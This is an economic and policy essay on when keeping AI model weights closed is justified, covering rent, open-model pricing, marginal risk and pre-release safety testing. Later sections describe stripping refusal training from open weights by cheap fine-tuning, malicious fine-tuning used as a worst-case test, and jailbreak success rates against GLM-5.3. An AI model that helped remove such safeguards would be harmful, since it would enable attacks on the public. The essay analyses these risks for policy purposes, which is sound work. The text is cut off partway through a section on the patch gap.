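# When closing AI models is justified, and whether large firms need closure to stay ahead of open development

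## What does it mean to close an AI model, and what is the argument against it?

A closed AI model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. Weights are the learned numbers that determine what a model does, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. Other people can use a closed model only through a service, if at all. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models are closed. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, Meta published those of Llama 4, and OpenAI has released both closed and open-weight models.

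Programmers argued over the same choice about ordinary software in the 1980s. The argument over AI models became an industry dispute in July 2026, when Nvidia, Amazon, Meta and more than two hundred other companies signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending open weights. Anthropic did not sign it. One argument against closing models is that a developer needs a better reason than the extra money, and that the largest firms would stay ahead even if they published everything. Judging this argument requires knowing roughly how developers make models and what they give away when they release one.

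### Making, copying and running a model

A model of this kind is a large network of simple units that pass numbers to one another, and each weight is the strength of one connection between units. A program sets the weights during training. The developer feeds the network examples, and the program measures how far each output is from the desired one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into stages. Pre-training gives the model its broad knowledge and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the result, partly through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples, such as radiological images for use in a hospital. Fine-tuning starts from finished weights, so people who could not pay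 for pre-training can often afford it.

Running a model, which engineers call inference, means passing a question or other input through the network to compute an answer. The weights don't change, but each answer takes computing power, and models that work through a problem in many intermediate steps take more.

Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. At two bytes each, 120 billion weights take up 240 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external disk. The cost of running a model depends heavily on its size. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that some of the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models, were about 400 times larger than others. People can run mid-sized open models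 privately for the price of the electricity, according to Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*. The largest models need racks of specialised chips.

AI models, like software, cost little to copy, and much of the case against closing them comes from software. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that open-source software relies on donated labour, which requires little from donors besides their time. Training a model, however, takes far more hardware and energy than volunteers can supply, and somebody has to pay for them before there is a model to share.

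### Degrees of access

The word "closed" covers several arrangements. Bengio and colleagues use a scale that runs from models no outsider can access to models anyone can rebuild. The table below adapts that scale and adds release to selected partners, which some developers use before a wider release.

| Degree of access | What a user can do | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing, unless the user works for the developer | Everything |
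| Selected partners | Use or test the model on agreed terms | Who gets in, for what purpose and for how long |
| Hosted access through an app | Use whatever features the app offers | Price, monitoring, refusals, changes, withdrawal |
| Hosted access through a programming interface | Build the model into other software | The same |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Adapt the model with the user's own examples | The same, and which examples the user may train on |
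| Open weights | Run, study, copy and alter the model on any suitable computer | The licence, and whether to publish the next version |
| Fully open | All of that, and rebuild or redesign the model from its data and code | Little, though some licences restrict use |

With hosted access, the model runs on the host's computers, and the host can monitor use, refuse requests, charge for access and withdraw it. The host keeps most of that power even when customers can fine-tune the model. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) note in *Open-Access AI* that OpenAI let customers fine-tune its models but barred some kinds of training material and required customers to put their data on its servers. The host can also change the model without notice. Siegel (2026) observes in *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years* that a user who asks the same question a year later and gets a different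 answer cannot tell whether the world changed or the vendor changed the model.

Publishing the weights ends nearly all of this control. The developer cannot recall the copies or make anyone install a correction, and users can remove safeguards by fine-tuning. The control that remains comes mostly from the licence. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, a term that a court could plausibly enforce against a large public company. A licence is weaker against other users. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition.

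A developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot take back weights it has already released. So in practice, a developer turns away from openness by keeping its next model closed. Alderson's *Open weights are quietly closing up* recounts how Meta did this with Muse Spark. Alibaba has increasingly offered new models first, or only, on its own service.

The last two rows of the table differ more than they appear to. A fully open model comes with its training data, code and documentation as well as its weights, and most releases that companies advertise as "open source" do not. Nobel and colleagues argue that even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have used Llama 2 to build something like Llama 3. The weights let users adjust the existing model, but changing its underlying design or training a larger successor requires the data. Siegel similarly distinguishes the code that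 runs a model from the code that built it, and thinks the second matters more for almost everything he wants from openness. *Untangling AI Openness*, a later article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, goes further and rejects the open–closed scale altogether, because a developer can share or withhold data, code, weights, computing power and operating records separately. That is right, but control still passes to the user when the weights are released, and most of the dispute concerns the weights.

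### The argument in four premises

The argument against closure circulates in several versions. Its premises, in order, are these:

1. Closing a model costs users and other developers something, so a developer needs a reason to do it.
2. Collecting rent (income above what it took to make and supply the model, including a fair return for risk) is not a sufficient reason.
3. Large firms lead through money and computing power whether or not they close their models.
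4. Large firms therefore do not need closure to stay ahead, and smaller developers who also close only fall further behind.

If all four hold, a developer who closes a model needs a justification other than rent, such as harm that a release would enable beyond what people can already do with existing tools. Smaller developers have to share their work to compete.

Premise 1 is mostly factual, but it includes a modest moral rule that anyone who imposes a burden on others owes them a reason. Premise 2 is a moral claim, so someone could agree with every measurement in the field and still think a firm may charge whatever customers will pay. Premises 3 and 4 are factual claims, and they could be false even if rent is a poor reason for closing anything. They are in the argument because a firm might accept premise 2 but object that it would lose its position if it published.

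An early version of premise 1 appears in *Why Software Should Be Free*, an essay from the early 1990s by Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement. He lists three material harms from restricting a finished program: fewer people use it, no user can adapt or repair it, and other developers cannot learn from it or build on it. On the first harm, he reasons that when a customer pays, money moves from one party to another and society as a whole loses nothing, but when a would-be customer goes without, that person loses and nobody gains. Running an AI model costs money, so that cost must be subtracted from the lost benefit. If a clinic would gain $300 a month from a model that takes $100 a month of computing to run, and the developer charges $500, the clinic declines and a net benefit of $200 a month is lost.

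Closed developers accept a good part of this. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good" whose only cost is the computing to run them. Hosted access reduces the first harm, because very large numbers of people use closed models every day. It does less to reduce the other two, and may do even less over time. Drew Breunig, cited by the technology publisher O'Reilly, observes that each new version of the leading models moves more of a product's behaviour out of layers that customers can edit and into the weights, which they cannot edit. To test premise 1, researchers would need to count the things people do with open weights that hosted access rules out, and the people who go without a model because of its price or terms.

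Premise 2 is weaker than Stallman's own view, which makes it easier to defend. He objected to restricting software even as a way of paying for it. Tolls on every street corner would raise money for roads, he argued, but they would also make the roads worse, so a society should fund its roads some other way. He also thought defenders of ownership were wrong to compare a restricted program with no program, when they should compare it with the same program unrestricted. That is a fair point about a program that already exists, but it is much less convincing for a model that nobody has trained yet, because the prospect of charging for access may be what brings in the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to train it. Stallman could say that people would write programs anyway because programming is fun, but that argument doesn't extend to buying chips. Siegel, who applies Stallman's case to AI,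 accepts that the money must come from somewhere and asks governments, companies and philanthropists to supply it.

Premise 2 avoids most of this difficulty. Under it, a developer may keep a model closed until it has recovered its costs and earned a fair return, but income beyond that, called rent, does not justify closure. A developer's costs, risks and revenues could show whether a particular closed model earns rent, but they cannot show that rent fails to justify closure.

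On premise 3, even advocates of openness often agree that scale favours large firms. Siegel concedes that the race to build ever larger models "may well stay with the giants". Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models closely, attributes the lead of the best closed laboratories to capital, talent, data and computing power, and to the advantage of designing the model, its tools and its servers together. A firm gives up some of that last advantage when it publishes its weights for others to run on all sorts of machines, which complicates the premise.

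Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, disagreed in a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He said that large firms had no clear advantage, and that if more investment meant more innovation, they would already have monopolised it. His own company is weak evidence for this, because it grew out of a hedge fund that owned 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Liang also said that money had never been the problem but export bans on chips were, which suggests that computing power matters a great deal. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, is better evidence against premise 3. It approached the performance of the leading American models in July 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

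A deeper objection to the words "whether or not they close" is that if open models became as capable as those of the big laboratories, the laboratories would lose their business model and with it their ability to raise capital. The blogger continuouswritting reports this objection in *Open-source communism* and disputes it. If the objection is right, the money in premise 3 comes from closure, and the premise assumes what it needs to prove. It would help to measure the gap between open and closed models and compare it with what each developer spent and whether its money came from selling closed access or from some other business.

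Premise 4 contains two claims that need separate support. Liang offers some support for the first. He said that closure gives only temporary protection, since even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up, and that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing because its real advantage was a team that knew how to invent the next thing. But he was speaking for a company that had a wealthy parent company and did not then need to sell much.

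An obvious problem with the second claim, that small developers who close fall further behind, is that large firms can also read what small ones publish. Nobel and colleagues warn in their later article that technology giants can use openness to entrench themselves. Sharing helps a small developer compete only if the customers and outside improvements it gains outweigh the help it gives its larger rivals. The histories of companies that switched between open and closed release are the natural place to look for evidence on both claims.

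### Niche products

A common counterargument is that large firms lead overall but not in every use. A company whose revenue comes from hundreds of millions of users has little reason to build or maintain a product that matters to only a few thousand. Bengio and colleagues give minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking as examples of uses for which outside developers adapt open-weight models. The economics paper *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* describes developers on Hugging Face doing much the same for many kinds of niche uses. Interconnects predicts that this will become the main business of open models once their builders stop trying to match the leading closed models on general tests.

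The point weakens premise 4. If large firms leave gaps, a small developer might close its model, serve one neglected group well and charge for it, without sharing anything or catching up with anyone. But it also strengthens premise 1, because closure hurts the users of neglected products most. Stallman's example was a laser printer that Xerox gave to MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The lab's programmers had programmed an earlier printer to alert users to paper jams, and they wanted the same for the new one. But its software was proprietary and Xerox had no interest in making the change, so the printer often stood jammed for an hour before anyone noticed. Whether AI users end up in the same position depends on how often companies withdraw models that small groups rely on, and whether anyone else can then take over the work.

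## When is income from a closed model rent, and when does it repay the cost of making it?

Premise 2 is that collecting rent is not a sufficient reason to close a model. To apply it, we have to distinguish rent from the rest of a developer's income. Bare land is the textbook case of rent, because the land would exist whatever the tenant paid. Rent is harder to identify in the income from a closed model, because nobody would have trained the model without expecting some payment.

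Once a developer has trained a model, it gains by serving customers at any price above the running cost, so everything above that cost looks like surplus. But before training, the developer needed the prospect of some of that money to go ahead. The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall used the term quasi-rent for such income, which resembles rent only once the investment has been made. The difference between a closed model's price and its running cost is therefore quasi-rent, and only part of it is rent.

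### A worked example

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model and sells access in units of a million tokens, where a token is a piece of text about as long as a short word. Each unit costs $1 in computing to serve, and customers buy 500 million units over the model's life. Development costs $2 a unit, so the developer breaks even at a price of $3. If it charges $8, it takes in $4 billion, spends $500 million on serving and $1 billion on development, and keeps $2.5 billion.

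Not all of that is rent, because some models fail. A training run may go wrong, or a rival may release something better in the same month. If half of all such projects earn nothing, a developer has to start two, on average, to get one that sells. Each success must repay $2 billion, or $4 a unit, which raises the break-even price to $5. At a price of $8, the surplus is $1.5 billion. If investors also require a 20% return on the $2 billion, the break-even price rises to $5.80.

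In general, the break-even price is *s* + *D*(1 + *r*)/(*pN*). Here *s* is the serving cost per unit, *D* the development cost of one project, *r* the return investors require, *p* the share of projects that succeed, and *N* the number of units a successful model sells.

| Assumption | Break-even price | Surplus at $8 |
|---|---|---|
| Every project succeeds | $3.00 | $2.5 billion |
| Half succeed | $5.00 | $1.5 billion |
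| Half succeed, and investors require 20% | $5.80 | $1.1 billion |
| Two in seven succeed | $8.00 | None |

The answer depends heavily on *p*, which outsiders cannot observe well. A developer defending its prices has a strong incentive to overcount its failures, and a critic who looks only at the model that succeeded will overstate the rent.

Now suppose the developer publishes the weights on the first day. Other companies can run the model for the same $1 and have no development cost to repay. If the developer charges $8, they can undercut it, and with enough hosts and customers who switch readily, the price falls to about $1. Customers then pay $500 million for what would have cost them $4 billion, and people who would have paid $2 or $3 but not $8 can use the model too. The developer recovers none of its $1 billion. A developer that foresees this will not spend the money unless it can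 hold the weights back for a while or expects to earn from something else.

### Patents and secrecy

In a 1962 essay on the economics of invention, Kenneth Arrow pointed out that knowledge is costly to produce and cheap to pass on. If anyone can use an invention freely, the inventor earns too little from it, so a free market will produce too few inventions. Exclusive rights let the inventor earn more, but the inventor will then charge for something that costs almost nothing to share, so too few people will use it. Arrow leaned towards public funding of research, but his account of the problem became the usual argument for patents and other exclusive rights.

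William Nordhaus worked out in 1969 how long a patent should last. Each extra year encourages some more invention, but it also keeps prices high for another year on everything people would have invented anyway. The gain from each extra year shrinks as the term lengthens, so the best term is finite.

Michele Boldrin and David Levine attacked this reasoning in *Against Intellectual Monopoly* (2008). They argued that inventors can usually earn enough from being first, because copying takes rivals time and money. They also argued that patent holders use their rights to block improvements. One of their main examples is James Watt, whose steam-engine patent Parliament extended to 1800. They say Watt used it to block rival engine builders, and that steam engines improved and spread much faster after it expired.

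AI models are a hard case for Boldrin and Levine's argument because copying the weights takes only hours. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, released the model as a service on July 16, 2026 and promised the weights for July 27. If the 500 million units in the example sold evenly over a year at $8 each, the eleven-day head start would bring in about $105 million above serving costs, a tenth of what the model cost. A shortage of chips could keep prices up for longer. According to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers. But in a shortage, every host with spare chips collects the higher price, whether or not it helped pay for the training.

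Even if Arrow and Nordhaus are right, their arguments don't justify everything closed developers do. A patent gives the inventor an exclusive right in exchange for publishing a description that others can learn from, and that right expires, usually twenty years after filing. A developer that keeps its weights private doesn't have to publish anything and decides when, if ever, its exclusivity ends, so Nordhaus's calculation of the best patent term doesn't apply to it.

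A patent holder can stop a rival who arrives at the same invention independently, but a closed developer cannot stop anyone from training an equally good model, so secrecy gives less protection than a patent in this respect. Secrecy also has no time limit, but AI models go out of date so quickly that a patent's twenty-year limit would hardly matter. The public loses more because the developer doesn't disclose how the model was made. Other manufacturers have the recipe for a drug when its patent expires, whereas other developers have neither the model nor instructions for building one when a closed model is retired.

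### What customers pay

Companies that run open models for others charge far less than closed developers do. Alderson puts the usual figure at under 10% of the leading closed models' price per token. The researchers Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found a similar gap in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. By their estimate, open models cost 87% less to run and had about 90% of the performance of closed ones on release, according to Conffab's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*

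A price gap of this kind does not show how much of the closed price is rent. In the example, the hosts charged $1 and the developer $8, which is also a gap of about 87%, but the rent ranged from nothing to $2.5 billion depending on how many projects failed. Prices per token can also mislead because models differ in how many tokens they use, as Dubach points out in *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*. If an open model is 87% cheaper per token but needs three times as many tokens for the same job, it is 61% cheaper for that job.

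Nagle and Yue also estimated that customers would have cut their spending by more than 70%, saving about $25 billion a year, if they had moved to open models wherever that made sense. The data came from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models. Closed models had about 80% of the usage there and 96% of the revenue, according to ITPro's *Open source AI models are cheaper than closed source competitors*, so customers were paying roughly six times as much per token for closed models as for open ones.

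The $25 billion is not a measure of rent either. Some of it repaid training costs, and some paid for things that benchmarks don't measure, such as a contract that guarantees confidentiality. The figure is also out of date. According to MIT Sloan, the data cover May to September 2025, and customers have since moved toward open models. In July 2026 Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on OpenRouter by weekly use, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. A later count by the investor Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, gives open-weight models 69.1% of the tokens. OpenRouter's customers can switch more easily than most, so the wider market has probably moved less. But a company selling a closed model can no longer count on its customers' habits to protect its prices.

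### Anthropic's income and costs

Critics of closed developers often cite gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. Estimates for Anthropic vary widely. Epoch AI, a research group, used press reports of a 40% margin in 2025. Analysts at PitchBook (2026) estimated about 44% for the second quarter of 2026, before Anthropic had published its accounts. Wing's *Kimi*, from an investment firm, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of more than 80% on sales through Anthropic's programming interface, which exclude free users and subscribers. Those users may cost more to serve relative to what they pay.

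A high gross margin is weak evidence of rent. In the example, a developer that charges the break-even price of $5 has a gross margin of 80% but earns no rent.

The accounts Anthropic filed for its stock market listing in autumn 2026 allow a rough check on the estimates. Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) reports second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion and computing spending of $5.6 billion. Sacra's *Anthropic* reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and spending of $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure. If all of that spending had gone to serving customers, Anthropic would have kept 52% of its revenue in the second quarter and 42% in the third. Some of it went to other things, so the margin over serving costs was probably higher, unless Anthropic had large serving costs besides computing.

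Anthropic as a whole has not earned rent so far. On Epoch AI's figures, it took in $1.8 billion more in 2025 than it cost to serve customers, but spent $4.1 billion on training. In the first nine months of 2026 it had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, and only one of its last seven quarters was profitable, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). The company blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). It also cited $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding charitable charges and stock-based pay, it had an operating margin of 15%.

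Company accounts combine several models, however. Anthropic trains its next model while it sells the current one. If it trained one model a year, each costing twice as much as the last, it could report a loss every year even though each model earned one and a half times its training cost. Calculating the rent on a single model requires its development cost, its lifetime revenue and a fair share of the cost of failed projects.

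Investors evidently expect much more than cost recovery. Sacra gives Anthropic a 2026 valuation of $1.5 trillion, more than ten times the $141 billion that, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, the company had raised by the end of June. Someone who buys shares at that price pays earlier shareholders for the rent they all expect. The buyer then needs large profits just to earn an ordinary return, but that does not make those profits a cost of making the models.

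Part of the expected profit is fair payment for risk. Tully counts $630 billion in computing contracts, and Anthropic must pay 70% of that whether or not it uses the capacity. If demand falls short, the shareholders bear the loss.

### Open weights as generic drugs

Competition from open models may limit any large rents that closed developers come to earn. Alderson borrows loosely from the theory of contestable markets, which holds that even a firm with few rivals will keep its prices down if its customers have a cheap and credible alternative. He thinks that if the leading developers raised prices fivefold overnight, a huge number of customers would switch to open models, especially for less demanding work. He compares this to the market for drugs, where he says companies cut the price of an old treatment once a generic is available and seek profits from newer ones.

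Anthropic's recent pricing loosely fits this account. Nolan reports that price cuts on new model versions and negotiated discounts cost the company about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. That is under 4% of the third quarter's revenue, and OpenAI was cutting its prices at the same time, so competition from open models may be only part of the explanation. Sacra lists Anthropic's price per million output tokens as $10 for Sonnet 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1. The gap could reflect cheap competition on ordinary work and little competition on the hardest work, or the stronger model could simply cost more to run.

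Alderson admits that the theory is an imperfect fit. It assumes that a new competitor risks almost no money it could not get back, but training a leading model risks a great deal. Customers will also pay much more for better models and for a contract with a very large company. The companies that publish open models can also stop, and some have begun to do so by tightening their licences.

The comparison with drugs is weaker still because a generic contains the same active ingredient as the original, while an open model is only a substitute for a closed one. The law lets other firms make a generic once the patent expires, but an open model exists only if another company chooses to pay for the training and publish the result. Open weights therefore restrain prices mainly on work that slightly older models already do well. On the hardest work, the best closed models compete mostly with one another.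 Drug prices also do not always behave as Alderson describes. Richard Frank and David Salkever found in 1997 that American brand-name prices tended to rise after generics arrived, apparently because the remaining customers cared least about price.

### Who would pay for the next model?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, defended income from closed models in a post about Kimi K3. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in the most advanced models. He also thought their dominance could lead to "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) rejects both claims as misunderstandings of how markets create value.

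Interconnects favours open models but agrees with Ball about investment. Strong open models leave closed laboratories with less profit to put into their next models and less to promise investors.

Economists would describe published weights as a public good, because one person's copy takes nothing away from anyone else's and the developer cannot exclude people who have not paid. Everyone who wants the weights would therefore prefer that somebody else pay for the training. Artzi raises a similar worry about distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. He writes that if open developers rely on it heavily, they are "largely hitchhiking" at the closed developers' expense. But according to the copy of Ball's post on bubbles.town, Ball did not think distillation could explain K3's performance, and Interconnects considers its contribution small at most.

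Running a model is not a public good, because a chip that is busy with one customer's question cannot answer another's. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* points out that research costs the same however much a model sells, while the cost of serving it grows with revenue. Even if every model were open, companies would still compete to run them for paying customers. Ball's "communism" could apply only to the training, and a government that paid for training would not also have to run the service.

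The evidence from companies that already publish their models is mixed on whether openness pays. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimated from Hugging Face data that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They conclude that publishers expect to gain later, by learning from what outside developers do with a model and applying it to the next one. This conclusion assumes that companies choose sensibly. Jamison and Yu set the costs in their calculation to match the choices companies had made, then attributed the shortfall to expected future gains. The calculation does not show whether those gains arrive.

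Jamison and Yu also cite work by Habibi suggesting that companies have less reason to publish as their models approach the frontier, which helps Ball's case. But Bedor, in *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad*, expects chip makers, startups, business customers and OpenAI's larger rivals to fund open models for their own commercial reasons.

Premise 2 excludes only rent, which is by definition income that wasn't needed to get the model made. Ball's argument works well against a stricter rule. If developers had to publish a model on the first day and had no other income, nobody would spend the $1 billion in the example.

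Ball could reply that the surplus on one model pays for the next, which usually costs more, but a developer can raise that money from investors if the next model is likely to repay its cost. Parekh reports that Anthropic raised $110.8 billion in new financing in the first half of 2026, while its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash.

A better reply is that those investors came because they hoped for an enormous return, and a limit on the winners' income would have kept some away. If anyone could enter the race, developers would keep entering until winners and losers together earned no more than an ordinary return. Even a huge surplus for one winner would then contain no rent, because it would only offset the others' losses. In practice a newcomer needs a great deal of money, scarce chips and scarce researchers, so the winners may well earn more than was needed to attract investors. How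 much more is an open question, and the strength of Ball's objection depends on the answer.

It also depends on how bad a slowdown would be. Interconnects agrees that lower profits would delay the most capable models, but calls this a net good because cheap models would reach more businesses, a few labs would hold less power, and people would have more time to deal with new capabilities. It does not expect this to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the most valuable companies in the world. Someone who expects the next models to cure diseases would consider the delay a serious loss.

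### Which income premise 2 rules out

Someone who accepts premise 2 can still allow a closed developer's price to cover computing, reliability and support, which any host of an open model could charge for too. The price can also cover development, failed projects and the return investors required before they would fund the work.

Premise 2 excludes any income beyond this that a developer receives only because nobody else can run its model. If half of projects fail, the developer in the example recovers the cost of its successful project and a failed one after selling 286 million units at $8, a little over halfway through the model's life. After that, if its investors need no further return, it needs another reason to keep the weights private. Demanding the weights at 143 million units, when sales have covered only the successful project, would be unfair because the developer would not yet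 have recovered the cost of the failed one.

Outsiders cannot yet locate that point for any real model, so a developer that denies having reached it may be telling the truth. Anthropic's losses are consistent with such a denial. But the company is in a poor position to reject premise 2 outright, because it is a public benefit corporation. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it acknowledges a duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects.

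Cost recovery is only a temporary reason for keeping a model closed. A retired model no longer earns anything, so its developer cannot cite cost recovery for withholding it unless publishing the old weights would help rivals copy the models it still sells.

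## When does withholding model weights prevent harm?

A developer that has recovered its costs needs some other reason to keep a model's weights private. The most serious candidate is safety: with the weights in hand, people could do harm that they couldn't otherwise do. For safety to justify closing a particular model, four things must be true:

1. The model adds a serious danger.
2. People who would misuse it have no adequate substitute, meaning another model or tool that gives them roughly the same capability.
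3. Safeguards would hold better on a hosted version than on published weights.
4. The harm avoided is greater than the benefits lost.

Most developers that withhold weights still sell access to their models, so the choice is usually between publishing a model and hosting it. Harm that people would do through the hosted service anyway is not a reason to keep the weights private.

### Marginal risk

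*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the method's six steps. The assessor specifies a threat, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. Next, they estimate how much risk the release would add and how hard that added risk would be to defend against. Finally, they state the uncertainties and assumptions.

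Releasing one more model that writes good English adds little to the risk from scam emails. An open model can write convincing ones, but criminals already produce them by hand or with hosted chatbots, and spam filters and bank checks work the same way however the message was written.

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to say how much open models added to the risk of cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also found that earlier studies had examined different steps of risk assessment under different assumptions, which helped explain why researchers disagreed.

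The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises an objection to judging releases one at a time: small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even if each looks acceptable. If ten releases in a row each make some attack 5% more likely than it was before, the attack ends up 63% more likely. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept the objection and ask developers to check periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

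Marginal risk is still the right measure for a single company's decision, because withholding a model prevents very little harm if five equally capable ones are already public. It is too lenient for a law, which could stop many releases at once, so regulators should consider how much risk those releases would add together. It can also mislead a company that releases a model every few months, because each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next.

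### Why nobody can undo a release

The developer of a hosted model trains it to refuse harmful requests and also runs separate software that screens conversations and flags accounts to ban. Only the refusal training comes with published weights, and fine-tuning removes it cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who removed it from the largest Llama 2 chat model for under $200 of computing. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, a far more capable Chinese model. Tse and colleagues note that the attacker doesn't even have to collect harmful examples, because the model can write them. Only one person has to do this, since everyone else can download the altered copy.

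Researchers have stripped safeguards from a hosted model too, through its fine-tuning service. But a host can notice this and cut the customer off.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and its effects are uncertain, waiting to learn more has a value of its own. Suppose that publishing a model instead of hosting it would bring $2 billion of benefits, spread evenly over two years, with a 10% chance that criminals use the weights to do $15 billion of damage. Publishing today is worth $500 million on average. If the developer instead hosts the model for six months and by then knows for certain whether it is dangerous, it gives up $500 million of benefits but publishes only if the model is safe. Waiting is therefore worth 90% of the remaining $1.5 billion, or $1.35 billion, which makes it the better choice even though publishing today also has a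 positive expected value.

If the developer learns nothing from six months of hosted use, the delay costs $500 million and brings no benefit. It also achieves little if another company publishes an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

### Testing the worst case before release

Users can remove a model's refusal training, so a developer that tests only the version that refuses learns little about what the weights make possible. OpenAI tried to address this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how they made the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, a procedure they call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag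 challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system.

The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI was already selling. And o3 fell short of "High", the capability level at which OpenAI's rules call for stronger safeguards. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might make open models slightly more capable in biology but would not advance them substantially.

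On these results, OpenAI was probably right to publish, because people who wanted to misuse gpt-oss already had adequate substitutes, but the margins were narrow. Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that gpt-oss scored within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The best models on that test scored within five points of the estimated score for human experts.

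OpenAI also set the threshold, ran the test and made the decision. Its engineers could get more out of the model in 2025 than nearly any outsider, so their result was a reasonable upper bound on what the model could do that year. But people can keep the weights indefinitely, and techniques for getting more out of them keep improving. Comparing the model with other open models can also miss small increases in capability.

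### What GLM-5.3 added for hackers

Open models have since become much more capable. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws and published it in August 2026. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's tests comparing GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had decided in April not to release Mythos Preview to the public because of its hacking ability.

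In one test, each model made 410 attempts to turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into complete attacks. Vonk relays that GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times. In another test, with 100 tasks based on open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, and the older Claude Opus 4.6 never did. With so few successes, the differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview could easily be due to chance.

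Newer closed models were still ahead. Baptista and Chen report that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on a benchmark for building attacks, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

Fasano and colleagues then tried to get past the safeguards. Simple techniques worked on GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells closed models and gains if people think open ones are dangerous, so outside confirmation matters. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. On safeguards, it had already found that GLM-5.2 would help develop attacks.

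These results suggest that GLM-5.3 met three of the requirements for closure when Z.ai published it: it added a serious danger, no open model offered the same capability, and a well-guarded hosted version would have been harder to misuse. It is much less clear whether the harm exceeds the benefits. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use the model too. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, pointed out on October 6 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model more than a month after its release. This is only weak evidence against the most alarming predictions, because a month is short and an attacker who runs a model privately leaves its developer no record.

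### How quickly a security fix becomes an attack

A study from Epoch AI in late October measured one danger more directly. When Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixes a security flaw, it publishes the corrected code before most users receive the update. During this delay, known as the patch gap, an attacker can work out the flaw from the correction and attack people who don't have the update yet. This used to take time and considerable expertise.

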